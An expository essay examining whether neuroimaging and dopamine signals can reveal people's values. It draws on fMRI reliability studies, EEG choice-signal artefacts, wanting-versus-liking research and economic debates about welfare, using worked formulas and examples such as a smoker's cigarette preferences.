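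None of these experiments measured value, and a decoder fitted to choices can correct for some reversals. If the signal in a voxel always fell as value rose, the decoder would give that voxel a negative weight and lose no accuracy. A voxel is a problem if its signal reverses in some tasks but not in others. Among the voxels that responded in opposite directions to arithmetic and recall, 48 per cent had a signal that matched oxygen use in one task and opposed it in the other. A decoder that relied on such voxels could work well for choices between snacks but fail for choices between holidays.

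### Averaging over cells and movement

Each voxel combines the activity of a huge number of neurons, which may respond to value in different ways. In the monkey experiment with bundles of juice, 107 neurons fired more for bundles the animals preferred and 45 fired less. If all 152 responded equally strongly, an instrument that added up their firing would detect only (107 − 45)/152, or 41 per cent, of the total response. With equal numbers of each kind, it would detect no response. The fMRI signal isn't a simple sum of firing, but opposite responses can still obscure information that an electrode would reveal. Averaging also combines neurons whose firing depends on the alternatives in different ways.

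Movement is a problem for any scan that lasts an hour. Even after researchers exclude the people who move most, as Smith and colleagues did, smaller movements stay in the data, though various methods can correct for them. Most of the error from movement is random, but some could be systematic. If people shift slightly when they see a snack they love, a decoder could learn to detect that movement. It would then predict choices in the scanner without using brain activity, and would fail for anyone who lay still.

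### Scanning the same people twice

Researchers estimate the total random error by repeating a scan. They usually summarise the agreement between the two sessions with the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), which is roughly

ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + error variance)

An ICC of 0.4 means that 40 per cent of the variation in scores reflects stable differences between people. By a common convention, anything below 0.4 is poor and anything above 0.75 is excellent.

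Elliott, Knodt and colleagues (2020), in *What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?*, combined 90 experiments involving about 1,000 people. The average test-retest reliability (ICC) was 0.397 in experiments where researchers reported all their results. The average was 0.705 in 13 others, where researchers reported only the ICCs above some threshold. Such selective reporting makes fMRI look much more reliable than it is.

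Many of those experiments used old scanners and varied methods, so Elliott and colleagues also analysed two recent datasets. In one, 45 people did seven tasks twice, about 140 days apart. In the other, 20 people did four tasks twice, about 79 days apart. The ICC for the brain region each task was meant to activate ranged from 0.067 to 0.485. Both datasets included a monetary reward task meant to activate the ventral striatum. In the meta-analysis, measurements were less reliable for regions deep in the brain than for the cortex, which is a problem for studies of the NAcc because it is a deep region.

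The scanners themselves worked well, measuring people's average cortical thickness with an intraclass correlation (ICC) of about 0.95. But reliability isn't enough, since cortical thickness wouldn't help determine whether someone wants tea.

Elliott and colleagues attribute the low ICCs to the tasks. Neuroscientists designed most of them to produce the same response in everyone, because that makes it easier to find out what a region does. If winning money activates everyone's ventral striatum by nearly the same amount, researchers can easily locate the response but can't reliably rank people by it, because even a small error is large compared with the differences between people and makes the ICC low.

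Behavioural tests can have the same weakness. In the Stroop test, people name the colour of a printed word while ignoring the word itself. Almost everyone slows down when the word names a different colour, but Elliott and colleagues cite an average ICC of only 0.45 for differences between people in how much they slow down, barely above the fMRI average. Other behavioural measures are much more reliable. In *The YOUth cohort study*, adults repeated a task that required holding back a response. Their behaviour had an average ICC of 0.85, while brain activity during the same task averaged 0.44 or 0.52, depending on which conditions the researchers compared.

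Neither test measures preferences, which can change between sessions, and an ICC counts even real changes as error. If some participants arrive hungry in March and others in June, a perfect measure of what a sandwich is worth to them would have a low ICC. Repeated bids or ratings would have the same problem, so a fair comparison would need scans and ratings from the same sessions.

### Choices made during the analysis

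To process raw scans, researchers blur the images slightly to reduce noise, correct for movement, fit a model of when the brain should respond, and choose which conditions to compare. There are several defensible ways to do each step.

Demidenko, Mumford and Poldrack (2024), in *Impact of analytic decisions on test-retest reliability of individual and group estimates*, measured how much these decisions matter. They used a task in which a cue shows people how much money they could win or lose, a standard way to study how people anticipate reward. They combined five levels of blurring, four ways to handle movement, three models of the task and four comparisons between conditions, giving 240 ways to analyse the same scans. They applied all 240 to scans from three groups of 60, 81 and 120 young people.

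Better processing can help, but it did not make this task reliable. Even the best analysis had a median intraclass correlation (ICC) of only 0.44 to 0.55, depending on the group.

The choice of comparison had one of the largest effects on reliability. To isolate the anticipation of money, researchers usually take the brain's response to a cue that offers money and subtract its response to a neutral cue that offers none. Demidenko and colleagues got more reliable results by comparing the response to the money cue with the unmodelled parts of the scan. But this comparison also includes activity from seeing a cue and preparing to press a button, so it is harder to interpret as a response to reward.

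A standard formula explains the trade-off. If two conditions are equally variable, with an average reliability of ρ and a correlation of r between them, the reliability of the difference is

(ρ − r) / (1 − r)

Suppose the measurements in two conditions each have a reliability of 0.8 and correlate at 0.7. The difference between them then has a reliability of 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33, because subtraction removes most of the reliable but irrelevant signal they share and keeps the error from both. The most reliable brain measure may therefore be further from what the researcher wants to know, so using it would reduce random error but increase target error.

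Having many possible analyses also makes it easy to find a false result. A team that ran ten independent analyses of pure noise, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, would have a 40 per cent chance of at least one positive result. Analyses of the same scans are not independent, so the chance would be lower, but still above 5 per cent. Smith and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping to one cut-off for selecting voxels.

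Behavioural research involves analytic choices too. The standard model that predicted best differed between the two lottery datasets that Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani used. But other researchers can refit a few models of choice in an afternoon to see whether the conclusion changes. With scans, researchers start making analytic choices long before they fit a model of value.

### What unreliable measures do to a correlation

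Random error makes a real relationship look weaker. Elliott and colleagues give the standard formula for this effect, called *attenuation*:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Suppose the strength of people's NAcc responses has a true correlation of 0.6 with how much they spend on treats. If the brain measure has a reliability of 0.4 and the spending measure 0.8, researchers should expect to observe

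0.6 × √(0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 0.34

The true relationship accounts for 36 per cent of the variation in spending, but the observed one accounts for only about 12 per cent. Perfect spending data would raise the observed correlation to 0.38, while a brain measure with a reliability of 0.8 would raise it to 0.48, so improving the scans would help more.

Attenuation also means that studies need more participants. Researchers need about 19 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.6, and about 65 to have the same chance of detecting one of 0.34. Elliott and colleagues calculate that with a typical task and a true correlation of 0.3, which they consider moderate, a study would need more than 214 people even if its behavioural measure were perfect. It would need over 2,000 if the true correlation were 0.1. The median fMRI study had 28.5 participants.

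Small studies can also make weak relationships look strong. With a true correlation of 0.3 and a reliability of 0.397 for the brain measure, the expected observed correlation is 0.19. A study of 28 people would need a correlation of at least 0.37 to reach statistical significance, which would happen only about 16 per cent of the time. Every significant result would be about twice the expected correlation or more. If journals published only those results, readers would see consistently strong correlations that larger studies failed to reproduce.

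Scanning each person for longer makes the brain measure more reliable. If the errors in different sessions are independent and the underlying response is stable, averaging k sessions gives a reliability of

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Starting from 0.4, it takes six sessions to reach 0.8. Whether the extra sessions are worthwhile depends on the aim. The table shows three ways to use 60 scanning sessions to look for the relationship between NAcc responses and spending.

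| Design | Reliability of brain measure | Expected correlation | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people, one session each | 0.40 | 0.34 | About 75% |
| 30 people, two sessions each | 0.57 | 0.41 | About 60% |
| 15 people, four sessions each | 0.73 | 0.46 | About 40% |

A researcher who wants to know whether the relationship exists should scan more people, unless recruiting them costs much more than scanning them again. Someone building a preference model for one person has to scan that person for longer, because other people's scans do little to reduce the error in that person's scans. Elliott and colleagues recommend both more people and more data per person. They cite early evidence that longer scanning makes task fMRI more reliable, although task length had no detectable effect on reliability in their meta-analysis.

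### Differences between people and between options

These reliability figures mostly concern differences between people, whereas a preference model has to distinguish between options for the same person. Nora's brain might respond less strongly than Ben's to everything, by an amount that varies from month to month, but always respond more strongly to tea than to coffee. A study comparing Nora with Ben would have a low ICC, but a decoder comparing her responses to the two drinks within one session could be very accurate.

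*Functional MRI Can Be Highly Reliable* (Kragel, Han and colleagues, 2021) raises a related objection to the findings of Elliott and colleagues. Its preprint, *fMRI can be highly reliable, but it depends on what you measure*, argues that some uses of brain measures do not require reliable differences between people, and that average activity in one region is an outdated measure. Measures that combine activity across many voxels had short-term ICCs above 0.75 in eight studies of pain and a large study of emotional images.

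The pain results come from *Effect sizes and test-retest reliability of the fMRI-based Neurologic Pain Signature* (Han, Ashar and colleagues, 2021), which examined a weighted pattern of brain activity in 295 people. They show that fMRI can measure some mental states reliably. But a brain measure of pain is easier to test than one of preference, because experimenters can control how strong a painful stimulus is and check whether the measure changes with it. They can't set how much a person likes crisps in the same way, since four hours without food makes crisps more attractive to most people, but by an unknown amount.

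*Reliability in adolescent fMRI within two years* reports fairly high reliability in a task closer to preference. Teenagers chose between rewards at different times, and the whole-brain ICC was 0.74. However, the paper's statistical test suggests that the researchers calculated a separate ICC for each participant across the brain. If so, the result means that the same areas were active on both occasions. Areas involved in vision and button-pressing would produce that result even if the value signal were very noisy.

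Rearranging the formula from the section on individual scans gives the share of variation in a measure that reflects differences in value within one person:

share = sin²(π × (accuracy − 1/2))

The snack decoders' accuracy of 61.3 per cent implies a share of 0.12. The ratings, which people gave after choosing, imply a share of 0.79 to 0.90. Even if ratings given before choosing had matched only 70 per cent of choices, their share would be 0.35, almost three times that of the scans. Analysing each person separately avoids the problem of comparing people, but these scans are still less informative than a simple rating.

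### Apparent choice signals in EEG

EEG records electrical activity directly, so it avoids the errors that come from blood flow. But when two events happen within a second of each other, the brain's responses to them overlap, and researchers can mistake the combination for a third response.

Theories such as the drift-diffusion model describe a decision as a gradual accumulation of evidence, and researchers have looked for a signal of this accumulation in EEG. The signal should build up until the person responds, and more steeply when the choice is easy. Activity over the top and back of the head seems to follow this pattern, both when people choose between goods and when they judge images.

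Frömer, Nassar and colleagues (2024), in *Common neural choice signals can emerge artefactually amid multiple distinct value signals*, recorded EEG while people chose between pairs of consumer goods. They found two separate signals, neither of which looked like accumulating evidence. One followed the appearance of the goods and increased with how much the person liked the pair as a whole. The other peaked more than half a second before the response and was larger for easy choices, whereas the theory of evidence accumulation predicts more activity before the response on hard ones.

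Participants in this experiment had up to four seconds to choose, much longer than in most earlier ones. Frömer and colleagues realised that short decisions could create the appearance of accumulation. Suppose that seeing the options always produces the same brief burst of activity, which peaks 600 milliseconds later and has nothing to do with choosing. Researchers usually line up the recordings by the moment of the response before averaging them:

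| Choices | Time taken (ms) | Peak of the burst before the response (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 700, 800, 900 | 100, 200, 300 |
| Slow | 1,000, 1,200, 1,400 | 400, 600, 800 |

The average for fast choices rises steeply to a high level just before the response. The average for slow choices is lower and more spread out, but half a second before the response it is higher than the fast-choice average. The theory predicts this pattern, but here it comes only from the brain's reaction to seeing the options.

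To separate the two responses, Frömer and colleagues modelled the recording at each moment t as

EEG(t) = s(t − time the options appeared) + r(t − time of the response) + noise

where s is the activity that follows the options and r is the activity around the response. A computer can estimate both because the interval between the two events varies. If everyone took exactly 800 milliseconds every time, no analysis could separate them. fMRI researchers routinely use a similar method, since the blood response is slow enough for most events to overlap.

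Frömer and colleagues applied this model to four existing datasets. In one, 21 people chose between snacks within 1.25 seconds. In the others, groups of 40, 17 and 17 people made judgements about images. The usual analysis showed the apparent accumulation signal in all four. Once the model accounted for the overlap, no significant sign of the signal remained before the response in any dataset.

This doesn't prove that the brain never accumulates evidence. Three of the four groups were small, so a weak signal might not reach statistical significance. The model can also assign some accumulation to the period after the options appear if people vary a lot in how long they take to carry out their response. In Frömer and colleagues' simulations, though, the method still recovered accumulation signals, either in that period or around the response. Only one of the four datasets clearly showed a pattern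 that might fit accumulation, and that pattern had other possible explanations. A second dataset was ambiguous.

The finding matters for preference models because a brain signal can reflect value without indicating which option a person prefers. When Nora is offered a tea and a coffee, the signal that follows their appearance should be strong if she likes both and weak if she dislikes both. A decoder could use it to predict how much she likes the two drinks overall, but not which one she will order.

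The behavioural evidence does not depend on this EEG signal. In the same experiment, people chose faster and more consistently when one item was much better, as accumulation models predict. Methods that infer preferences from response times rely on that pattern and do not need EEG evidence of accumulation to be valid.

### From brain activity to a mental state

The last step is to interpret the activity. *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* (Cao and Reimann, 2020) defines *reverse inference* as using brain data to infer that a particular mental process is present. For example, a company might see activity in the ventral striatum when people look at a new package and conclude that those people want the product.

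Most brain regions respond to many things. In the more than 50 brain studies of consumers that Cao and Reimann summarise, researchers linked insula activity to expected losses, negative emotions, love for a brand and reward. A marketing team that saw only insula activity could not tell whether customers loved the product or thought it cost too much.

Bayes' rule shows how much the activity should change someone's mind:

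P(reward | active) = P(active | reward) × P(reward) / P(active)

Suppose a region is active in 80 per cent of the cases in which people anticipate reward and in 40 per cent of other cases. If the researcher initially thought there was a 50 per cent chance of reward, activity should raise this to

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 67 per cent

If the initial probability was 20 per cent, activity raises it only to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.32), or 33 per cent, so the second researcher should still think that reward is probably not the explanation. In both cases the activity doubles the odds of reward, because activity is twice as likely with reward as without it.

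Inferring preferences from behaviour works the same way. Suppose Nora would pick tea on 90 per cent of mornings if she preferred it, and on 30 per cent of mornings, out of habit, if she preferred coffee. Seeing her pick tea once would triple the odds that she prefers it, raising a probability of 50 per cent to 75 per cent. To compare the brain measure with the choice fairly, researchers have to know how often each occurs when the person does not have the preference in question.

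Decoders make this easier because researchers fit them to many examples, including snacks that people rejected, instead of assuming that activity in a region means reward. A pattern of activity can also be more specific than activity in a single region. If activity in each of two regions doubled the odds, and their errors were independent, activity in both would raise the probability from 20 to 50 per cent.

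But the decoder learns these probabilities in a particular setting. In a quiet scanner with plain pictures, the region above might be active for 80 per cent of the snacks people want and 40 per cent of those they do not. In a shop with flashing displays, it might still be active for 80 per cent of the wanted snacks, but also for 70 per cent of the unwanted ones. If a snack had a 50 per cent chance of being wanted, activity in the region would then raise that chance only to 53 per cent, while the decoder would still give 67 per cent. Researchers could correct the probabilities with new examples from the shop, but to get those examples they would normally have to record what people chose.

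## Which brain signal, if any, is a person's value

Suppose engineers removed all these errors, and a scanner could record every neuron in the smoker's brain as he went about his day. It would detect a burst of dopamine when he saw his brand in a shop, his brain's reaction to the smoke itself and, in the evening, the activity that accompanied his wish that he had quit. All three measurements could be exact and still rank smoking differently. However accurate the scanner, anyone modelling his preferences would have to decide which measurement to use, and using the wrong one would be a target error.

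This would hardly matter if the signals nearly always agreed, but neuroscientists have found several situations in which they do not.

### Wanting and liking

In the 1980s, most neuroscientists believed that dopamine produced pleasure. The psychologist Kent Berridge recalls in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that he believed this too, and assumed that wanting a reward and liking it always went together. He changed his mind after experiments that measured pleasure by facial reactions instead of choices. Human infants lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and apes, monkeys and rats make similar faces. An experimenter can put a solution straight into a rat's mouth and watch its face, so the rat does not have to approach the food.

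*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reports that drugs that block dopamine did not change rats' reactions to sweetness. Rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and dorsal striatum never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, yet they reacted normally to a sweet solution. They could still be trained to gape at the sweet taste. When researchers instead stimulated the dopamine system, rats pursued and ate more food but did not seem to like it more.

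Robinson and Berridge therefore think that dopamine produces motivation instead of pleasure. They write this motivation as "wanting", in quotation marks, because it can occur without any conscious desire. Research on people fits the same pattern:

| Case | What behaviour alone suggests | What other evidence suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Rats with almost no dopamine | Sugar is worth nothing to them | They like it as much as before |
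| Apathetic Parkinson's patients, who have little dopamine | Treats have lost their appeal | They give milkshakes normal ratings |
| Cocaine users choosing between a very low dose and salt water | They prefer the low dose | They call both worthless |

The cocaine users could press either of two buttons for an infusion. The cocaine dose was too low to change how they felt or measurably affect their heart and circulation. They often insisted that they had sampled both buttons equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. In a similar experiment, opioid users worked for a dose of morphine that they believed was a placebo, but did not work for a real placebo. They may have noticed a faint effect they could not describe. Even so, their choices implied a preference that they did not recognise as their own.

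In Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction, repeated drug use makes some people's dopamine systems react more strongly to drugs and drug cues, and the change can last for years. "Wanting" grows while liking stays the same or declines. If the smoker's dopamine system has changed in this way, a decoder that used his NAcc activity could predict his purchases well but greatly overestimate how much he enjoys smoking. The theory does not cover everyone who uses drugs, so a researcher would have to find out whether it applied to him. Robinson and Berridge cite an estimate that only 25 to 40 per cent of people who try heroin become addicted.

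Some evidence goes against a clean separation of wanting and liking. Rats lick sugar water in bursts, and *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* reports that dopamine-blocking drugs shorten these bursts, much as diluting the sugar does, which suggests that the drugs reduce pleasure. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* replies that a rat has to approach a spout to lick it, so licking also depends on motivation. The reply is reasonable, but it assumes that facial reactions are a purer measure of pleasure, which is part of the dispute. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, argues that there are good evolutionary reasons for a single specification of each reward to produce both the effort to get it and the emotion on receiving it. If so, wanting and liking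 should normally agree, and learned reactions to cues would be the main exception.

### Dopamine as a measure of surprise

Another theory treats the same bursts of dopamine as a learning signal. They report the prediction error, which the first section gave as

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

*When Should Neural Data Inform Welfare?* (Zhu, 2025) summarises the pattern that Schultz, Dayan and Montague described in 1997. An unexpected reward produces a burst of dopamine activity. Once an animal has learned that a cue predicts the reward, the burst follows the cue, and the reward produces little or no response. If the predicted reward doesn't arrive, dopamine activity dips below its usual level.

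A surprise signal is a poor measure of value because it depends on what the person expected. Suppose someone values a chocolate at 10 and a mint at 1, and expects nothing further afterwards, so that δ is just r − V(s):

| What happens | Expected | Received | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate arrives unexpectedly | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Chocolate arrives as expected | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Mint arrives unexpectedly | 0 | 1 | 1 |
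| Mint arrives instead of the chocolate | 10 | 1 | −9 |

A decoder that treated dopamine as value would rank an unexpected mint above an expected chocolate. The person's choices would have given the right order, so behaviour is the better guide in this case. When researchers solve the formula for value, any error in the expectation they assume produces an equal error in the value estimate. If they assumed the person expected 7 when the person actually expected 10, they would estimate the chocolate's value at 7.

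The signal is more useful when an unexpected cue appears, because the burst then reflects the value that the cue predicts. In many experiments, participants similarly do not know which picture will come next, but they learn roughly how good the pictures are on average. With γ = 1, a snack worth 4 would therefore produce an error of +1 among snacks that average 3, and −2 among snacks that average 6. Researchers would have to correct for the rest of the set, as they do for value signals that depend on the other options.

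The learning theory and the "wanting" theory both predict a burst when the smoker sees his brand. *Dopamine in the Brain* describes an experiment that tried to distinguish the two theories using mice that could not make dopamine. After a dose of caffeine, which made them active, the mice learned where to find food in a maze. They showed this learning on a later day, after a drug had restored their dopamine. The researchers concluded that mice need dopamine to seek rewards but not to like them or learn about them. This counts against the idea that all reward learning depends on dopamine, though dopamine could still contribute to learning in normal animals.

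Drugs can also raise dopamine chemically, so a researcher who used the formula to solve for r might infer a large reward even if the user felt no pleasure.

### Habits and cues

Robinson and Berridge retell a story by the psychologist Edwin Guthrie, who was explaining to a visitor that eating an apple was an excellent way to avoid smoking when the visitor pointed out that Guthrie was smoking. Guthrie always lit a cigarette after eating, and had lit this one without noticing. Anyone counting his cigarettes would have recorded it as another choice to smoke.

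Researchers test for habits in animals by training a rat to press a lever for food and then making the food less attractive, for example by pairing it with illness. If the rat keeps pressing, they conclude that the food's current value is not guiding its behaviour. The presses alone would suggest that the rat still wants the food, but its facial reactions to the taste could show that it now finds it disgusting.

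Robinson and Berridge object that this test shows only what the behaviour lacks, so it can't identify the cause. A rat might keep pressing out of habit, because a cue makes it "want" the food, or because long training has distorted its expectations. Some researchers instead identify habits by activity in the dorsolateral striatum, a region involved in learned sequences of movement. But rodents will work to have this region stimulated, and in people with cocaine addiction, more dopamine release there is associated with stronger craving. Activity there could therefore indicate habit or strong motivation. Robinson and Berridge also doubt that habit explains addiction, since people often have to find new ways each day to get money and reach a seller.

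Even if an action is confirmed to be a habit, the person may still value its result. Many people brush their teeth without thinking about it and would be sorry to lose the habit. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites research that explains habits as a way to avoid the effort of planning when time is short.

Cues can also change a choice by changing how much someone wants the option. Zhu, drawing on a 2004 model of addiction by Bernheim and Rangel, treats some of these choices as mistakes and describes the change in value as

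value with a cue = baseline value + κ × C

where C is the person's learned reaction to the cue and κ is the strength of the distortion. Zhu also describes a person with a long-run and a short-run self, whose values for an option are u_L and u_S:

value = λ × u_L + (1 − λ) × u_S

Here a cue reduces λ, the weight on the long-run self. Suppose the smoker values a cigarette at −2 when he is at home with nothing to remind him of smoking, and at 3 when he sees the display in a shop. At least three accounts fit:

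| Account | Value at home | Value in the shop | Value that counts in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cues distort his value | −2 + 0 × 5 = −2 | −2 + 1 × 5 = 3 | −2 |
| Cues weaken his long-run self | 0.8 × (−4) + 0.2 × 6 = −2 | 0.3 × (−4) + 0.7 × 6 = 3 | −4 |
| His needs have changed | −2 | 3 | 3 |

Sales records from the shop would suggest a value of 3. A perfect scan of his total value would also give 3 in the shop but −2 at home, and it wouldn't show which figure to use. The difference affects policy. If hiding the display caused him 3 points of inconvenience for each cigarette it prevented, he would be 4 − 3 = 1 point better off on the second account but worse off on the first.

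More detailed brain data could help to separate the accounts. In people with addictions, Zhu notes, drug cues produce stronger responses in the striatum and amygdala, while a prefrontal region involved in control is less active during drug seeking. This pattern makes a simple change in needs a less likely explanation. But hunger also makes people want food more, and few people would call eating when hungry a mistake. Researchers who treat the smoker's raised value as a distortion and the hungry person's as genuine are judging what is good for each person.

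### Whether economics needs the brain

Some economists think brain activity is irrelevant to their subject. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer made the best-known argument for that view in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2011), which other economists were already debating in 2006. They argue that economic models describe only what people choose, so facts about the brain cannot refute them.

*The idea of neuroeconomics*, a set of slides that makes the same argument, uses risk aversion as an example. Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec, who favour using brain data in economics, attribute much risk-averse behaviour to fear, and fear largely to the amygdala. For an economist, a risk-averse person is one whose utility function rises less with each extra pound. If utility is the square root of the winnings, a certain £50 has a utility of 7.1, while a coin toss for £100 has an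 average utility of 5. The model predicts that the person will take the £50, and this prediction is equally correct whether they do so from fear or after careful arithmetic.

This part of the argument is sound. Econlib (2006) agrees that a study of cats could not disprove a theorem about prime numbers, but complains that Gul and Pesendorfer come close to making economics a separate subject by definition. Gul and Pesendorfer also make a stronger claim, quoted in Noahpinion (2015), that a theory based on brain evidence either makes new predictions about choices, which economists can test with choices, or makes none and adds nothing. In their view, only choices can reveal a person's aversion to risk.

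That would follow if economists could observe every choice they needed, but often they can't. Nobody buys or sells the coastline, for example. The snack decoders of Smith and colleagues show that brain scans can help predict choices a researcher has not observed. *How mindless is standard economics really?* argues that standard economics has content that no general choice procedure can reveal, and that it already uses evidence other than choices.

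Bernheim (2008), in *On the Potential of Neuroeconomics*, takes a position between the two sides. He writes the process behind a decision as

z = Z(x, ω) and y = Y(z, x, ω)

where x is ordinary economic conditions such as price, ω is everything economists do not observe, z is neural activity and y is what the person buys. A government considering a cigarette tax needs to know how y changes with x. If two theories of the brain predict the same change, the government can ignore the difference between them. If they predict different changes, sales data might show which is right. And a model of the brain would contain a huge amount of detail that an economist would treat as noise anyway.

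Bernheim does not think these points justify dismissing brain data. The sales data may not exist or may come from unsuitable conditions, and even a partial understanding of the brain might help economists estimate the effect of the tax. But he wants advocates to name an economic question and explain how brain data would help answer it.

Camerer, Loewenstein and Prelec compare the mind to a company. Economists once treated companies as black boxes that turned labour and capital into products, and they learned a lot by studying the contracts inside them. Camerer and his colleagues suggest that economists could study the mind in the same way. Bernheim answers that economists study the inside of companies because people trade with each other there, whereas no one trades inside a mind. He adds that every explanation leaves another box unopened, and asks whether good economics requires string theory.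 His reply shows that the analogy does not prove that brain data will help. However, it mostly concerns what economists have traditionally studied, which matters little to someone who just wants an accurate preference model.

If a preference is just a pattern of choices, brain data can improve forecasts but can never show that someone chose against their preferences. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, reject this definition. They argue that Gul and Pesendorfer confuse the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists study broken pots to learn how people lived, and their theories are about those lives as well as the pots. Similarly, economists could use only data on choices and still study the mental states that cause those choices.

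One argument for treating preferences and beliefs as real is that scientists normally accept the existence of whatever their best theories require, such as electrons, unless they have a special reason to doubt the theory. Economics is a normal science, and its best theories of decisions refer to preferences and beliefs, so economists should accept that both exist.

Hayden and Niv's work suggests that people may often learn which action to take without assigning a value to each option, which is one reason to doubt that any brain signal is a person's value. But Dietrich and List distinguish the mind from the brain, and reject attempts to replace explanations based on mental states with ones based on brain processes. A preference could be real without being the activity of any particular set of neurons, just as a traffic jam is real even though no single car is the jam. In that case, the search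 for one value signal might fail even though people do have preferences.

The argument is less help in deciding which mental state is the preference. Dietrich and List define preferences by their role in directing action. By that definition, whatever made the cocaine users press the button was a preference for cocaine, so treating preferences as mental states leads to the same conclusion as inferring them from choices. Someone who thinks the users did not really prefer the cocaine has to give more weight to another role, such as producing pleasure or guiding what people endorse on reflection.

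Dietrich and List also distinguish between facts that the evidence does not reveal and cases where there is no fact to find. If the smoker has one true value for the cigarette in the shop, better evidence might identify it. Otherwise, a researcher who picks −2 over 3 is adopting a convention that no brain data could show to be correct.

### From a signal to a judgement about welfare

Zhu's paper sets out what researchers would have to show before using brain data to say what is good for someone. Zhu was an undergraduate when the paper appeared and reports no new experiments, so it relies on reasoning and existing literature, including Bernheim's. The paper separates three levels. Neural data are evidence about quantities, such as values and prediction errors, in a model of how someone decides. The model predicts what the person will do. A separate criterion, which Zhu calls U, defines what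 makes the person better off.

Consider an argument for banning cigarette displays. Smokers' striatal activity rises when they see a display, the rise measures a distortion of value, and undistorted values are the ones that matter, so the ban would make smokers better off. Only the first step is a measurement. Zhu proposes four conditions for an argument of this kind:

| Condition | What it would require for the display ban |
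|---|---|
| Valid measurement | The activity tracks the distortion across tasks and people, and nothing else explains it equally well |
| An identified model | Researchers have ruled out rival models with different implications for welfare, or have acknowledged them |
| A stated criterion | Advocates say why undistorted values should count |
| A workable policy | The government can apply the findings fairly and respect people's privacy |

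The condition on models is the hardest to meet. Zhu expresses the problem as two models, M and M′, that give every combination of actions a and neural data n the same probability:

P(a, n | M) = P(a, n | M′)

If the models classify different choices as mistakes, more data of the same kind will not show which classification is right. The three accounts of the smoker are an example, as long as researchers measure only his total value. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same kind of under-determination in behaviour, and here it remains even with brain data.

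Zhu's argument does not rule out the possibility that U is itself a brain quantity. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters could define welfare as the amount of liking a person experiences, and a good enough scanner would then measure welfare directly. But the claim that only pleasure matters is philosophical and would still need a defence.

Once people have agreed on a criterion, brain data can change their conclusions. If the criterion is pleasure, evidence that long-term smokers "want" cigarettes without liking them weakens the objection that a ban would deprive smokers of enjoyment. If the criterion is instead what people would choose by their own judgement in better conditions, without errors or lapses of self-control, evidence that cigarette displays trigger lapses would matter more.

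But brain data can't replace the criterion. Zhu gives the example of people whose brains respond strongly to pictures of environmental damage but who do little about it. Some researchers interpret the response as hidden concern. To conclude that governments should protect the environment more than people's choices imply, these researchers would have to show that the response is concern rather than a reaction to a vivid picture, and explain why it should count for more than the choices.

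### Lasting and moral values

The smoker cares about his children's future even while he is asleep or doing his tax return, but a scan then would probably show no activity that corresponds to this value. The value is a disposition, like the fragility of a glass that nobody has dropped. The brain must store it somehow, presumably in the connections between neurons, but it shows up in brain activity only when something evokes it.

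Even craving depends on the situation. Robinson and Berridge report that flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving for most of a long flight, when they know they can't smoke, but start to feel it near the end. Brain studies of cocaine users have found stronger dopamine responses when they could prepare the drug with their usual equipment than when the equipment was missing. An ordinary laboratory may therefore suppress the response that researchers want to measure. If the smoker's scan showed no reaction to cigarettes, he might not want them, or he might know that he couldn't smoke in a hospital.

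Moral values depend on the situation in more complicated ways. Suppose someone lies only to spare friends' feelings, and researchers try to measure how much they value honesty by scanning them while they consider twenty opportunities to lie. If none involved a friend, the scans would suggest that this person never approves of lying. Observing their behaviour could lead to the same mistake. A laboratory can present situations that rarely occur in daily life, but people may react differently to an imagined temptation than to a real one.

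Some values may be easier to find in the brain than others. Sarma and colleagues (2018) suggest a variant of the breakdown into mammalian values, cognition and culture. It places human-elaborated reward systems between the reward systems that all mammals share and the products of thought and culture. The human-elaborated systems support things like group membership, storytelling and giving gifts. Sarma and colleagues present this as only one possible breakdown.

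If the breakdown is roughly right, a brain signal is a good candidate for measuring how much a parent wants to comfort a crying child, but a much weaker one for measuring a belief in free speech. That belief may use general systems for language, memory and reasoning that also support the opposite belief. Knowing that these systems were active would not show which belief the person held.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that preferences are not basic. They note that "preference" can mean a tendency to choose one option, liking one option more, or judging it better all things considered. The cocaine users had a preference in the first sense and, by their own account, not in the other two. On their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values. A person evaluates the options by different standards, tries to combine the results into a ranking, and then decides. If the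 ranking does not exist until someone asks for it, a scan taken beforehand cannot detect it, and a scan taken during the decision may record a ranking that would have been different if the question had been asked another way.

Sometimes people cannot combine their standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a richer country without political freedom. A person might find that neither option is better, but that they are not equally good. If they were equally good, an extra £100 a year in the richer country should make moving the better option, but it might make no difference. A decoder that gives every option a number would be wrong about this person, because it would have to rank one country above the other or give them equal scores.

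Other values depend on what happened earlier. Giving a friend £20 may be generous, or it may just fulfil a promise to pay. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that a standard reward function, which adds up rewards from one moment to the next, can't easily represent the wish to keep a promise unless each moment's description includes the relevant history. A brain scan that measured someone's satisfaction at handing over the money would also leave out that history.

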